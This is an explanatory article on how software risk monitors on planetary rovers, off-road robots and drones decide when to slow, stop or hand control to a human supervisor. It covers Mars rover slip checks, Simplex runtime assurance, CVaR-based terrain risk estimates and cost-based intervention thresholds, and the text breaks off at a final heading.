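# Risk monitors for autonomous ground and aerial vehicles in hazardous terrain: how they decide when to intervene

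## What a risk monitor does and which hazards it watches for

A risk monitor is software that runs on an autonomous vehicle alongside the steering software and checks whether it is still safe to continue. If it isn't, the monitor slows or stops the vehicle, starts an escape manoeuvre, or calls for human help. Engineers build risk monitors for planetary rovers, off-road and underground robots, and drones and aircraft that fly close to the ground. Much of the difficulty is making the monitor intervene early enough to prevent damage, but not so readily that the vehicle becomes useless.

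A drive on Mars in October 2005 shows the whole sequence. NASA's rover Opportunity was to cross 45 metres of sandy plain, driving the first 35 metres blind. It would follow its commands without looking for obstacles, but check for wheel slip every 5 metres. According to *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005), the first check measured 44.5 percent slip, above the operations team's limit of 40 percent, so the rover stopped. This was its 603rd Martian day, or sol. Its left front wheel had sunk about 5 centimetres into the sand. The team on Earth studied the terrain and, two sols later, backed the rover 5.3 metres onto the rock where the drive had begun.

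Five months earlier, the same rover had driven without that check. Its wheels began to slip nearly 40 metres into a 90-metre drive, in a sand ripple only a third of a metre high, according to *Opportunity's Sol 446 Position, with Relative Heights* from JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rovers. The wheels kept turning enough to have covered the remaining 50 metres, and the rover stopped only when a turn at the end of the drive went wrong. By then the wheels were more than 10 centimetres deep in the sand (JPL, *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'*, 2005), and getting the rover out took more than five weeks.

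Slip is the share of commanded wheel travel that produces no matching movement over the ground:

slip = (distance commanded − distance achieved) / distance commanded

If the wheels turn far enough to travel 10 metres but the vehicle advances only 4, slip is (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.6, or 60 percent. At 0 the wheels grip perfectly, and at 1 they spin without moving the vehicle. A value above 1 means the vehicle is sliding backwards while its wheels drive forwards. Opportunity's twin, Spirit, reached 125 percent slip on a slope of more than 25 degrees.

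Counting wheel rotations cannot measure how far a rover has actually moved, because a wheel can turn without gripping the ground. The Mars Exploration Rovers instead used visual odometry, which measures movement by tracking ground features between camera images. *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, by Maimone, Cheng and Matthies, describes the steps. The software picks out distinctive points in a pair of stereo images and computes their three-dimensional positions. The rover moves a short way and takes a second pair, in which the software finds the same points again. If a point was at *p* and now appears at *q*, then *q* = *Rp* + *T* + error, where *R* is a rotation and *T* a shift common to all the points. The *R* and *T* that fit best give the rover's own motion.

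Visual odometry needs visible texture, which fine sand often lacks. During the escape from the ripple, the only usable features were the rover's own tracks. Each step also took nearly three minutes to process on the rover's 20 MHz processor, so the team settled for a spot check over a 20-centimetre step after every 5 metres of blind driving. On such a step, a slip of 44.5 percent means the rover advanced about 11 centimetres. Later rovers could use the method more often. Maimone, Patel and colleagues (2022) report that Curiosity used it for over 87 percent of its driving in its first nine years.

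### Planner, monitor and supervisor

Every system of this kind has three roles. The planner is the software that chooses the vehicle's route and motion. The monitor runs alongside it and can trigger an intervention, which is any action that overrides the planner. The supervisor is the person responsible for the vehicle while it operates, whether on site or remote. An intervention in which the supervisor takes direct control is called a takeover. The division of work between people and software can change within a single drive. On sol 603, people had planned the first 35 metres of the rover's route, and its own planner was to choose the route only for the last 10 metres.

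A monitor is useful even alongside a good planner, because a planner can choose the best available path without indicating whether that path is safe enough to take. Planners estimate traversability, which is how safely and easily a given vehicle can cross a given patch of terrain, and use it to compare paths. In an invented example, a planner scores the risk of three paths from 0 (harmless) to 1 (certain loss). On firm ground the scores are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and it picks the first path. On a worsening slope they are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and it picks the first again. It outputs a path both times, with no indication that the best option is now far more dangerous. *CUSP* (Kang and Seo, 2026), a paper on an alarm for off-road robots, identifies this gap in learned navigation models, which keep generating paths even when every candidate is hazardous.

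An alarm that triggers when the planner's best score passes a threshold works only if the score reflects the hazard. In Kang and Seo's field tests, robots got into trouble on cross-slopes and banks where the way ahead looked drivable, and alarms based on existing navigation scores caught few of these cases. The Opportunity rover also missed some hazards. It could detect rocks and other geometric hazards but could not recognise slippery sand from a distance, so human drivers marked suspect areas as keep-out zones.

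This problem is easy to miss because "lethal" has two senses. In a navigation map, which divides the ground into cells, a lethal cell is one that the vehicle must never enter. More broadly, a lethal hazard is any terrain or state that would destroy or strand the vehicle, or could kill someone. The two don't always match. Tall grass detected as a wall produces lethal cells where there is no danger, while no lethal cell marked the ripple that nearly stranded a rover on sol 446. A planner that avoids every lethal cell can therefore still steer the vehicle into a hazard missing from the map.

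### Runtime assurance and the Simplex idea

Engineers call the general arrangement runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a filter between the vehicle and an unverified primary controller, which may be a planner, a neural network or a human pilot. The primary controller proposes an action. If the action keeps the vehicle safe, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise a backup controller replaces or modifies it.

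The best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way to upgrade control software without shutting down the plant. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow one that has been proven correct. The fast program runs first, under a time limit, and can rearrange the items in the list but not alter them. A single pass through its output then checks that the items are in order. If the output fails this check or the program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct even if the fast program is faulty.

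A vehicle's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because often no one can say whether a steering command is correct. Simplex uses an easier test, allowing a command if the simple controller could still recover afterward. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, whose complex normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region that a simpler secondary controller, derived from the older 747's, can handle.

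Sha and colleagues define the safety margin for falling off a cliff as the shortest distance to the edge. For a moving vehicle, the margin must also account for speed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. A monitor that intervenes only after a limit is violated would act too late in this case. It has to intervene at the boundary of the states from which the vehicle can still recover, and that boundary is farther from the hazard at higher speeds.

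Simplex is attractive for autonomous vehicles because developers can retrain or replace the planner without verifying it again. The safety argument depends on the monitor and the fallback, which is the pre-checked safe action the vehicle takes when the monitor triggers it. Simplex is still in active use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) bases its supervision of learned controllers in operation on Simplex, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the idea from control to perception.

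The guarantee holds only for a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it lapses when reality differs too much from the model. This weakens it on rough ground, where soil often differs from the model. To allow for this, Naik, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Monitor for Off-Road Planning with Uncertainty Bounded Bekker Costs*, vary each soil parameter by up to 20 percent either way and use the deepest sinkage that results. Their monitor works with any planner that outputs waypoints on a cost map. It slows the vehicle when dangerous ground comes into view, requests a new path if the current one runs too close, and stops the vehicle if no new path arrives in time. The evidence for it comes from simulation and a static loading test on a bench.

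Many fielded monitors are only partial versions of Simplex. Opportunity's slip check had one threshold and one fallback, stopping, which was enough because a parked rover is stable. Kang and Seo's alarm has no fallback and leaves the response to the planner or a person. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most runtime assurance protects the vehicle's immediate safety but does not check whether it can still complete its mission. By that standard, a rover that stops at every doubtful rock is safe even if it never reaches its destination.

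### The hazards and their warning signals

How much a monitor can do depends on when it can first detect a hazard. Some hazards are visible from a distance, but others produce no signal until the vehicle is already in them.

| Hazard | Warning signal | Before contact or after? |
|---|---|---|
| **On the ground** | | |
| Rollover | Slope in the height map; measured roll and pitch | The map warns before; measured tilt only once the vehicle is on the slope |
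| Sinkage and entrapment | Sinkage predicted from a soil map; measured slip | Prediction before, if the soil type is known; slip only after |
| Drop-off | Ground that falls away or is missing in camera or range data | Before, unless a crest hides it |
| Collision | Obstacle in camera or range data; position close to a keep-out zone | Before |
| Wheel or motor damage | Rocks visible in images; high motor current, a stalled wheel, a wheel climbing too high | Images before; the rest after |
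| **In the air** | | |
| Striking terrain | Predicted flight path that meets the ground | Before |
| Losing position | Too few ground features to track | Before impact, but after the position estimate has begun to fail |
| Losing the radio link | No message for a set time | Only after the link has gone |
| Running out of energy | Battery voltage and charge used | Before |
| Landing on unsafe ground | Slope or lack of texture in images; tilt and sideways speed at touchdown | Images before; touchdown readings after |

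Even the signals in the "before" rows can fail. Kang and Seo note that a ditch behind a crest does not appear in a low camera's image until the robot is on top of it. Spirit's right rear wheel stalled on a potato-sized rock buried in the soil, where no camera could have found it, and freeing the wheel took a week. A monitor on a ground vehicle therefore usually needs two layers, one that looks ahead at the shape of the terrain and one that measures what the wheels and body are doing now. The second layer detects a hazard only after the vehicle has reached it, but it can limit the damage. For example, Opportunity's slip checks every 5 metres did not locate soft sand in advance, but they limited how far the wheels could dig before someone looked.

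In the air, one hazard can easily lead to another. NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity ended its last flight in January 2024 over steep sand ripples with few visual features. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that about 20 seconds after takeoff the navigation system could no longer find enough surface features to track. The investigators think the resulting errors most likely brought the helicopter down onto a slope with high sideways speed, and that the impact made it pitch and roll so fast that its rotor blades snapped. The loss of tracking gave roughly 12 seconds of warning before the helicopter was back on the surface, and it came when the helicopter was already descending.

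One failure can also remove the fallback meant for another. ArduPilot, a widely used drone autopilot, can be set to return a drone to its launch point when the battery runs low, but the return requires a good position estimate, according to *Battery Failsafe* in its manual. When failures occur together, another autopilot, PX4, takes the more severe action. If one lost link calls for a return and another for a landing, the drone lands, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*.

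### Four outcomes and the time left to act

Every decision to raise an alarm or stay silent can turn out in four ways, and Mars has supplied an example of each.

| | Continuing would have been unsafe | Continuing would have been safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm in time** | Correct alarm: Opportunity, sol 603 | False alarm: Curiosity on the edge of a rock |
| **No alarm in time** | Miss: Opportunity, sol 446 | Correct silence: Opportunity, sol 601, when slip peaked at 2.5 percent |

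In the Curiosity case, described in a NASA mission update, sand nudged the rover off course and its right side clipped a large rock. An onboard check detected that the wheels were climbing higher than expected and stopped the drive. Operators on Earth saw nothing particularly dangerous in the terrain and told the rover to continue. The entry for sol 603 is less certain than it looks because the rover stopped, so nobody knows whether it would have got stuck.

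Safety engineers call a false alarm a "spurious trip" and a missed hazard a "failure on demand". In *Risk Structures*, Gleirscher (2019) gives the example of an airbag, where a spurious trip means it opens without a crash and a failure on demand means it stays shut in a crash. He stresses that the harm from either error depends on the situation. A false alarm could delay a rover by a day, but it could force a low-flying aircraft into a violent and unnecessary manoeuvre.

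Whether an alarm comes in time depends on its lead time, which is the interval between the alarm and the last moment at which an intervention can still prevent harm. For example, a hypothetical robot moves at 2 metres per second towards a ditch and needs 2 metres to stop. An alarm 10 metres from the edge gives a lead time of 4 seconds, because the robot can travel 8 metres before it must brake. An alarm at 4 metres gives 1 second. An automatic stop could work in both cases, but a person might manage only the first, since Kang and Seo cite 2.5 seconds as the time road designers allow for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard.

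Even a supervisor who sees the danger in time may be unable to help. Hobbs and colleagues recount a training flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a hard turn and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, who was in another aircraft and had no access to the student's controls, radioed orders to recover as the jet passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, but the student could not respond. At about the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

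A supervisor on Earth can't step in during a drive on Mars. Digital Trends puts the signal delay at up to 20 minutes, and controllers typically sent Spirit and Opportunity commands only once per Martian day. When Opportunity dug itself in again in 2006, it ended the drive on its own with its rear wheels already partly buried, and The Planetary Society's *Mars Exploration Rovers Update* reports that the team found out early on a Monday morning. A monitor whose supervisor is hours away can't get an answer within seconds, as it could from one on site, so it must complete the intervention alone and leave the vehicle in a state that will stay safe until someone reads its message.

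## Estimating risk when the terrain is uncertain

A monitor must estimate how dangerous the ground ahead is from sparse, noisy and partly blocked sensor measurements. A useful estimate therefore includes both a single number for the likely damage, delay or loss from crossing a patch and how wrong that number could be. Near a drop-off, the possible error often matters more than the number itself.

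### From range readings to a risk score

Off-road robots commonly measure the ground with lidar, which times laser pulses to find distances. Software separates the returned points into ground and obstacles, then builds an elevation map by dividing the ground into square cells and estimating a height for each. *ProTrav* (Zuo, Prágr and colleagues, 2026) computes slope, roughness and step height from each small window of this map. Slope is the angle between the horizontal and a plane fitted to the heights in the window. Roughness is the root-mean-square distance of the points from that plane, and step height is the difference in height between the highest and lowest points.

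They then divide each feature by the limit for the robot, take a weighted average *g* and convert it to a cost of 2*g*³ / (1 + *g*³). In an invented example, the weights are equal and slope, roughness and step height are each at half their limits, so *g* is 0.5 and the cost is 0.22. When all three are at their limits, *g* is 1 and the cost is 1. The curve gives small bumps a low cost and stops any single extreme value from dominating.

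Every height in the map has an error, and the error grows with distance. *STEP* (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a wheeled robot with 10 centimetres of ground clearance, which would need angular accuracy better than 0.06 degrees to detect a 10-centimetre step from 100 metres away. Slope, roughness and step height each combine several neighbouring heights, so the errors in all of those heights affect them.

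The usual shortcut of averaging the possible heights before computing the features can hide a drop-off completely. Suppose the ground beyond an edge is out of view and is equally likely to be 40 centimetres above or below the robot. The average height is level with the robot, so the computed step is zero, although the real step is 40 centimetres up or down. Zuo and colleagues instead generate many complete surfaces that fit the readings, compute the cost on each one, and use the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations of those costs as the risk score.

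The simulated test used two routes near a partly unseen cliff, with ten runs per route. With features computed from average heights, the robot fell 8 times on the first route and 10 times on the second. Averaging the cost over many surfaces reduced the falls to 2 on the first route, but the robot still fell in all 10 runs on the second. Adding the 1.645 standard deviations reduced the falls to 1 on each route. On mountain terrain that the lidar covered densely, the same planner reached every goal with all three scores, so the benefit came from handling unseen ground better.

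Even an accurate estimate of the terrain's shape is not enough to judge risk. In one of the field trials by Zuo and colleagues, the robot started too close to a mound of loose soil by mistake and selected a path up it because the shape was better there than on the mound's side. The supervisor stopped the run because loose soil gives little grip. To catch such cases, the software also needs a terrain class, such as mud, rock or vegetation, from camera images or the strength of lidar reflections. The class is uncertain too, and a wrong label can make a hazard look like easy ground.

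### Why an average misleads near a lethal hazard

In a hypothetical example, a vehicle can cross either of two patches of ground. Patch A always has a traversal cost of 0.3. Patch B has a cost of 0.1 in 95 percent of cases and 2.0 in the other 5 percent, perhaps because a crust sometimes gives way. B's mean cost is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.195, so a planner that minimises mean cost will choose B.

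Value at risk, or VaR, is the lowest cost that a patch exceeds in no more than a chosen fraction of cases. For a fraction of 10 percent, B's VaR is only 0.1, because B exceeds 0.1 just 5 percent of the time. It would still be 0.1 if the bad outcome cost 2,000. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost within the worst fraction. B's worst 10 percent consists of the 5 percent of cases that cost 2.0 and another 5 percent that cost 0.1:

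CVaR = (0.05 × 2.0 + 0.05 × 0.1) / 0.10 = 1.05

| Measure | Patch A | Patch B | Patch it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.195 | B |
| VaR, worst 10 percent | 0.3 | 0.1 | B |
| CVaR, worst 10 percent | 0.3 | 1.05 | A |
| Worst case | 0.3 | 2.0 | A |

The worst case also favours A here, but comparing worst cases ignores how unlikely the bad outcome is. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) remark in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that a car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. CVaR lies between the mean and the worst case, and the chosen fraction determines where. In this example, CVaR favours A for fractions below 47.5 percent and B for fractions above that.

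Papers differ in how they write the tail fraction. Majumdar and Pavone use α for it, so the worst 10 percent is α = 0.1. STEP uses 1 − α, so the same tail is α = 0.9.

### How STEP builds risk into a route

STEP, short for Stochastic Traversability Evaluation and Planning, uses CVaR at every stage from mapping to steering. Engineers at JPL and Caltech developed it for wheeled and four-legged robots in caves, mines and tunnels. *STEP* (Fan, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version, and Dixit and colleagues later added more hazards and recovery behaviours.

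The software first scores each map cell for several hazards. Collision risk depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle, step risk on the height gap between neighbouring cells, and tip-over risk on the slope and the direction the robot faces. Slip risk depends on the shape and material of the surface, and weak lidar reflections indicate mud or water.

Drop-offs are harder to score because the only sign of one may be a gap in the readings. When a robot turned a corner into a new room, floor that the lidar had not yet covered registered as a pit. The later version therefore marks a gap as a drop-off only if nothing blocks the view and the robot has seen the place from sufficiently different positions. Similarly, the robot in *SAFARI* (Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues, 2026), which searches for hazardous objects, counts a place as clear only if its camera could have detected an object of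 the assumed size there.

STEP next combines the hazards. It treats each one as an independent, normally distributed cost with its own mean and variance, and takes a weighted sum. If the sum has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

CVaR = μ + σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / (1 − α)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution. The multiplier on σ is 0.20 at α = 0.1, 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 1.75 at α = 0.9. An invented cell with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 therefore scores 0.24, 0.36 or 0.55, depending on the setting. STEP's maps show anything above 0.5 as risky, so raising α is enough to change the cell's category. If a closer look reduced the standard deviation to 0.05, the score at α = 0.9 would fall to 0.29.

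The formula is fast to compute, but a lethal hazard rarely produces normally distributed costs. For patch B with α = 0.95, it gives about half the true average cost of 2.0 for the worst 5 percent of cases. The independence assumption can also make the estimate too low, for example where ground is both steep and slippery.

Two planners then use the finished map. The first plans a long-range route that minimises total CVaR plus a small penalty for distance, and excludes cells with lethal risk. The second plans the next few moments of motion. It picks a promising trajectory from a library that includes the previous plan and a braking manoeuvre, then refines it within limits on speed, acceleration, roll, pitch and risk. If the refinement fails, it uses the best-scoring trajectory in the library that avoids a collision. If every trajectory would hit something, the vehicle brakes as hard as it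 can.

### STEP in simulation and underground

Fan and colleagues ran 50 simulations with random maps and a goal 8 metres away. At α = 0.05 the planner usually took shorter paths, and at α = 0.95 it made long detours over safer ground. Raising α therefore made the planner more cautious, as intended. However, the simulated robot always had its exact position and followed its path perfectly, whereas errors in position and path following are two of the most likely problems in a cave.

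A wheeled robot explored two levels of an abandoned Los Angeles subway, in an area of about 200 by 100 metres. Raising α enlarged the obstacles on the map and closed narrow openings. The team's earlier software ignored uncertainty, and it often switched back and forth between plans as sensor noise made obstacles appear and disappear. In a Californian lava tube, a four-legged robot covered 420 metres in 24 minutes and mapped 1,205 square metres of rough ground.

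The hardest test was the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots searched an underground course with one human supervisor per team. Dixit and colleagues describe six difficult regions: narrow office corridors, a warehouse in disarray as if after an earthquake, a stairway drop in a tight passage, a passage full of pipes and debris, a low cave entrance, and a small cave of loose rock. They report that the robots planned safe paths through all six, but they show the results as maps and planned routes, with no success rates, collision counts or competing planner on the same course. The results are good evidence that STEP can work in such places, but they don't establish how often it fails. Dixit and colleagues also note that STEP does not predict moving hazards such as falling debris, and that it assesses terrain the same way at every speed.

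STEP uses conditional value at risk (CVaR) to choose a path, but no CVaR value makes it alert a supervisor. When no plan meets the risk limit, the software can lower the CVaR parameter α until a riskier plan qualifies. This helps a trapped robot escape, but it also hides the fact that no plan met the original limit, which a monitor should act on. The optimiser can also exceed the limits on risk and tilt, with a penalty added to its objective.

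The closest thing to a monitor in STEP is a set of separate recovery triggers. If the robot pitches too far, it backs up along its own track. If it stays still when the planner commands motion, it wiggles its wheels, and if that fails, the mission ends. An independent monitor could still use STEP's map to compare the CVaR of the chosen path with a fixed threshold, using an α that the planner can't change.

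### Axioms for a robot's risk measure

CVaR is one way to reduce many possible costs to a single number. To compare the alternatives, Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that certifies robots and demands a deposit large enough to cover what a robot's operation might cost. They treat the size of this deposit as the robot's risk and propose six axioms that any sensible rule for setting the deposit should satisfy.

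| Axiom | What it requires | Common measures that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A robot that costs at least as much in every circumstance needs at least as large a deposit | Mean plus variance |
| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount | None of these |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit | Mean plus variance; entropic risk |
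| Subadditivity | Two robots together never need more than their separate deposits combined | Mean plus variance; entropic risk; VaR |
| Comonotone additivity | Two costs that always rise and fall together earn no discount | Mean plus variance; entropic risk; standard semi-deviation |
| Law invariance | Identical cost distributions need identical deposits | None of these |

Entropic risk gives large costs exponentially more weight, and standard semi-deviation takes the mean and adds a measure of how far costs rise above it. Mean plus variance satisfies translation invariance, because adding a constant to the cost raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged, although Majumdar and Pavone list it as failing this property too.

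A risk measure that breaks an axiom can lead a robot to make absurd choices. In one of their examples, a controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely conditions, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same conditions. The first is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75 and the second's is 3.44, so a robot using that measure picks the second. In another example, VaR rates a gamble with a 20 percent chance of a ten billion cost as less risky than one whose cost never exceeds 3, because the first gamble's cost at the chosen quantile is 1.99 and the second's is 2.

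The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation has the same flaw as the mean plus variance. Suppose patch C always has a cost of 1, and patch D has a cost of 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. D is never worse than C, but its mean of 0.9 plus 1.645 standard deviations of 0.3 gives it a score of 1.39, while C scores 1. *ProTrav* and STEP both use formulas of this form, and STEP's is a true CVaR only when the costs are normally distributed.

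A measure can satisfy all six axioms without being cautious. Expected cost, which led to the choice of patch B, satisfies them, as do CVaR and the worst case. Majumdar and Pavone also question whether subadditivity and comonotone additivity apply to low-level control, where a robot cannot perform the parts of a task separately. For an all-or-nothing event such as a collision, they accept a simpler rule that limits its probability.

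Kafkasyali and colleagues compute such a probability from a map of expected harmful events per square metre. If *N* is the expected number of events over the area a path covers, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*N*). For example, 0.01 events per square metre over 20 square metres gives *N* = 0.2 and a probability of 18 percent. Because the map stores a rate per unit of area, its cell size doesn't affect the result.

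### Unfamiliar ground and dangerous ground

All of these measures assume that the possible costs and their probabilities are known. On unfamiliar terrain they often aren't, and engineers handle this in three main ways.

A probability distribution, as in STEP, makes the fullest use of the data but can give high confidence to wrong estimates on ground unlike any in the data. Using the worst case within set bounds avoids the need for exact probabilities. *Proprioceptive Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments* (2026) certifies a location as safe only if the largest plausible slip there stays below a threshold. It extends this certificate to nearby ground by assuming a limit on how sharply slip changes with distance. In the experiments, that limit came from the true slip values, which a rover on new ground would not have, and an abrupt change of soil could violate it.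 Naik and colleagues' monitor, which uses a 20 percent range for soil parameters, also depends on its bounds being right. Bounds that are too narrow may exclude the true values, but widening them too far leaves little ground to drive on.

A novelty score measures how different an input is from the model's training data. It can indicate that a prediction is unreliable, but it does not measure danger. *EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) treats novelty and danger separately. Its network predicts traction, which is achieved speed divided by commanded speed, or 1 minus slip. The network outputs a probability for each range of traction values and a measure of how much similar terrain the training data contained. This approach is called evidential learning because the network estimates how much evidence supports each prediction.

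Familiar terrain can be dangerous because patches that look identical may behave differently. Cai and colleagues found that similar-looking vegetation could either let a small car through or slow it sharply. More driving does not remove this uncertainty if the sensors can't distinguish the patches. A novelty score would be low on such ground because the robot has crossed plenty of it, so EVORA plans with the CVaR of traction instead. In simulation, as a smaller tail fraction made the planner more cautious, success levelled off and then fell because the planner predicted so little movement that it got stuck in dead ends.

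EVORA penalizes unfamiliar terrain, meaning terrain whose novelty score passes a cutoff. In a simulation using data from two forests, a stricter cutoff raised the success rate by up to 30 percent but made trips longer. Outdoors, a four-legged robot trained on 5 minutes of walking data made six trips with the penalty without human intervention. Without the penalty, the robot got stuck and people had to steer it out. The test area had much taller vegetation than the training area, so avoiding unfamiliar terrain worked well there.

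It works badly when the unfamiliar ground is safe. Cai, Queeney and colleagues (2024), in *PIETRA*, trained a small car for 10 minutes on flat floor and turf, then placed it in an arena with tall artificial bushes and a skateboard ramp. Both were new to the car, but the ramp was drivable. PIETRA blends the learned prediction with a simple physics model and weights each by its evidence. If the physics model has a fixed evidence of 12 and the learned model has 1,200 on familiar ground, the learned model gets 99 percent of the weight. If its evidence falls to 1 on strange ground, it gets 8 percent. (The 1,200 and the 1 are invented.)

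Each method made 20 runs. PIETRA failed once, when the car drove off the ramp too early and rolled too far. EVORA failed three times by leaving the arena, because it took wide turns around everything new. The physics model alone failed four times, partly because it overestimated the grip of the familiar concrete floor. These differences are small for 20 runs each, and a motion-capture system supplied the car's position. PIETRA also did best in simulation, with a prediction error of 2.78 on terrain rougher than the training data, compared with 3.10 for the physics model and 3.35 for EVORA.

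The fallback's accuracy depends on its physics model. PIETRA's model for bare ground predicts traction from slope alone, so it would predict good grip on unfamiliar, level soft sand. A monitor that relied on that prediction could miss the kind of hazard that trapped Opportunity.

Novelty and danger also call for different responses, because another look can reduce a vehicle's uncertainty about the terrain but can't make a cliff safer. *UGV-Conditioned Multi-UAV Informative Planning on a Shared Exposure Belief* (Oerlemans, Shi and Popović, 2026) applies this distinction to a simulated team of drones and a ground vehicle. Uncertain cells have a higher risk score until a drone inspects them, and the drones favour cells near the vehicle's route. This reduced the vehicle's total exposure to threats by 38 percent compared with replanning from terrain types alone. Kang and Seo's alarm instead learns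 about danger from the moments when people took over.

### Calibrating the estimate

Some recent work improves the inputs to the risk estimate or changes what it predicts. *TravSUITE* (2026) trains one network both to fill gaps in the map and to predict traversability, with uncertainty for each. Learning to fill the gaps improved the traversability estimates in every experiment. *EGT* (2026) predicts what will happen when a particular controller tries to follow a particular path, and it counts slipping or tipping if the vehicle strays from the path or falls behind as a result. This suits a monitor better than a score for the ground alone, because a slope that one controller handles easily may be too difficult for another.

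*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) uses conformal prediction because the probabilities in a map of terrain labels are not true probabilities. In this method, engineers run the model on cases where they have the true answer, rank the errors and choose a margin large enough to cover the desired share of them. The map then gives each cell a set of possible labels, built so that the sets contain the true labels with the chosen probability.

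*Probabilistically-Safe Bipedal Navigation over Uncertain Terrain via Conformal Prediction and Contraction Analysis* (2025) applies the same idea to ground height for a walking robot. The paper uses 490 map points to train the height model and 210 to calibrate it. For 85 percent coverage, the standard method uses the 180th smallest of the 210 errors as the margin. On one simulated terrain, the calibrated margins let the robot cross poorly mapped ground and finish in fewer steps than the baseline.

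The guarantee applies only if the new ground comes from the same distribution as the calibration data, so it is weakest on unfamiliar terrain, where it matters most. The stated probability may also cover just one step. If errors at different steps were independent, a monitor with an 85 percent chance of being correct at each step would have less than a 4 percent chance of completing 20 steps without an error. At 99.5 percent per step, the chance would be about 90 percent.

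## Setting the threshold at which the monitor acts

Even when a monitor estimates risk accurately, engineers must decide how much risk should trigger an intervention. The right threshold depends on the drawbacks of intervening, how often the intervention works and how much the operators stand to lose. If engineers can quantify these factors, they can calculate the threshold. Often they have only a noisy measurement or an uncalibrated score, and must set a limit based on past driving instead.

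### The cost rule

Let *p* be the chance of losing the vehicle if it continues, *L* the size of that loss, *C* the cost of intervening and *e* the share of losses that intervening prevents. Continuing costs *pL* on average. Intervening costs *C* plus the losses that happen anyway, which average *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Intervening is therefore cheaper when *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to

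*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

The threshold for *p*, the probability of losing the vehicle if the monitor does not act, is *C* / (*eL*), where *C* is the cost of intervening, *e* is the fraction of losses that intervening prevents, and *L* is the cost of a loss. For example, if stopping a robot costs $300 in lost time, the robot is worth $150,000, and stopping prevents 80 percent of losses, the threshold is 300 / (0.8 × 150,000) = 0.0025, or 1 in 400. At exactly that risk, about 399 of every 400 stops are false alarms, but the 400 stops cost $120,000 and save $120,000 on average, so a monitor can be worth having even when nearly all its stops are false alarms.

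The value of *e* depends on lead time. If the same robot is so close to an edge that braking would work only 20 percent of the time, the threshold rises to 0.01, because a late stop is less likely to help but just as disruptive. The rule also covers only two choices, intervening now or never. A monitor that will soon get a better reading can wait for it, but only while the vehicle can still recover.

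### What moves the threshold

Suppose losing the robot would also kill someone, and the operators value preventing a death at $10 million, another invented figure. *L* becomes $10.15 million and the threshold falls to 0.000037, about 1 in 27,000. *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, by Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, describes how NASA engineers assess the triggers that abort a crewed rocket launch. They count the loss of the mission, which a false alarm causes, separately from the loss of the crew, which a miss can cause. They measure a trigger's benefit by how much it reduces the chance of losing the crew, and leave out triggers that are ineffective or would abort too many sound flights.

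Some interventions are dangerous themselves. If an intervention has a probability *r* of causing the same loss *L*, its cost rises by *rL* and the threshold becomes

*p* = *C* / (*eL*) + *r* / *e*

With *r* at 0.001, the threshold for the robot alone rises from 0.0025 to 0.00375. With a life at stake, it rises from 0.000037 to about 0.0013, or roughly 35 times higher. The threshold can't fall below *r* / *e*, however large the loss, because below that point the intervention causes more losses than it prevents.

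Flight termination is an extreme example of a risky intervention. It switches off all of a drone's controllers and can release a parachute, and PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration* warns that there is no way to recover from it. For most other failures, PX4 by default holds for a set time before taking the chosen action, so that the user can override it. The pause reduces the harm from a false alarm but uses up lead time.

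The cost rule also needs a calibrated *p*, meaning that about 1 in 400 of the situations rated 0.0025 would end in a loss. If the model understates risk fivefold, the monitor won't act until the true risk is 0.0125. If it overstates risk fivefold, the monitor will act at 0.0005 and stop the vehicle far too often. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes the same two errors in road vehicles, where overconfident mistakes create hazards and underconfidence keeps the vehicle from operating.

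Checking calibration at such low risks is difficult. Among 4,000 comparable situations rated 0.0025, engineers should expect about 10 losses, but chance alone would often move that count to 7 or 13. Few teams can accept losing ten robots for such a rough estimate. Kang and Seo do not treat their alarm's score as a probability, because their training method gives extra weight to rare hazards. The score can rank moments by danger but can't be used in the cost rule.

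### A limit that no mission gain can override

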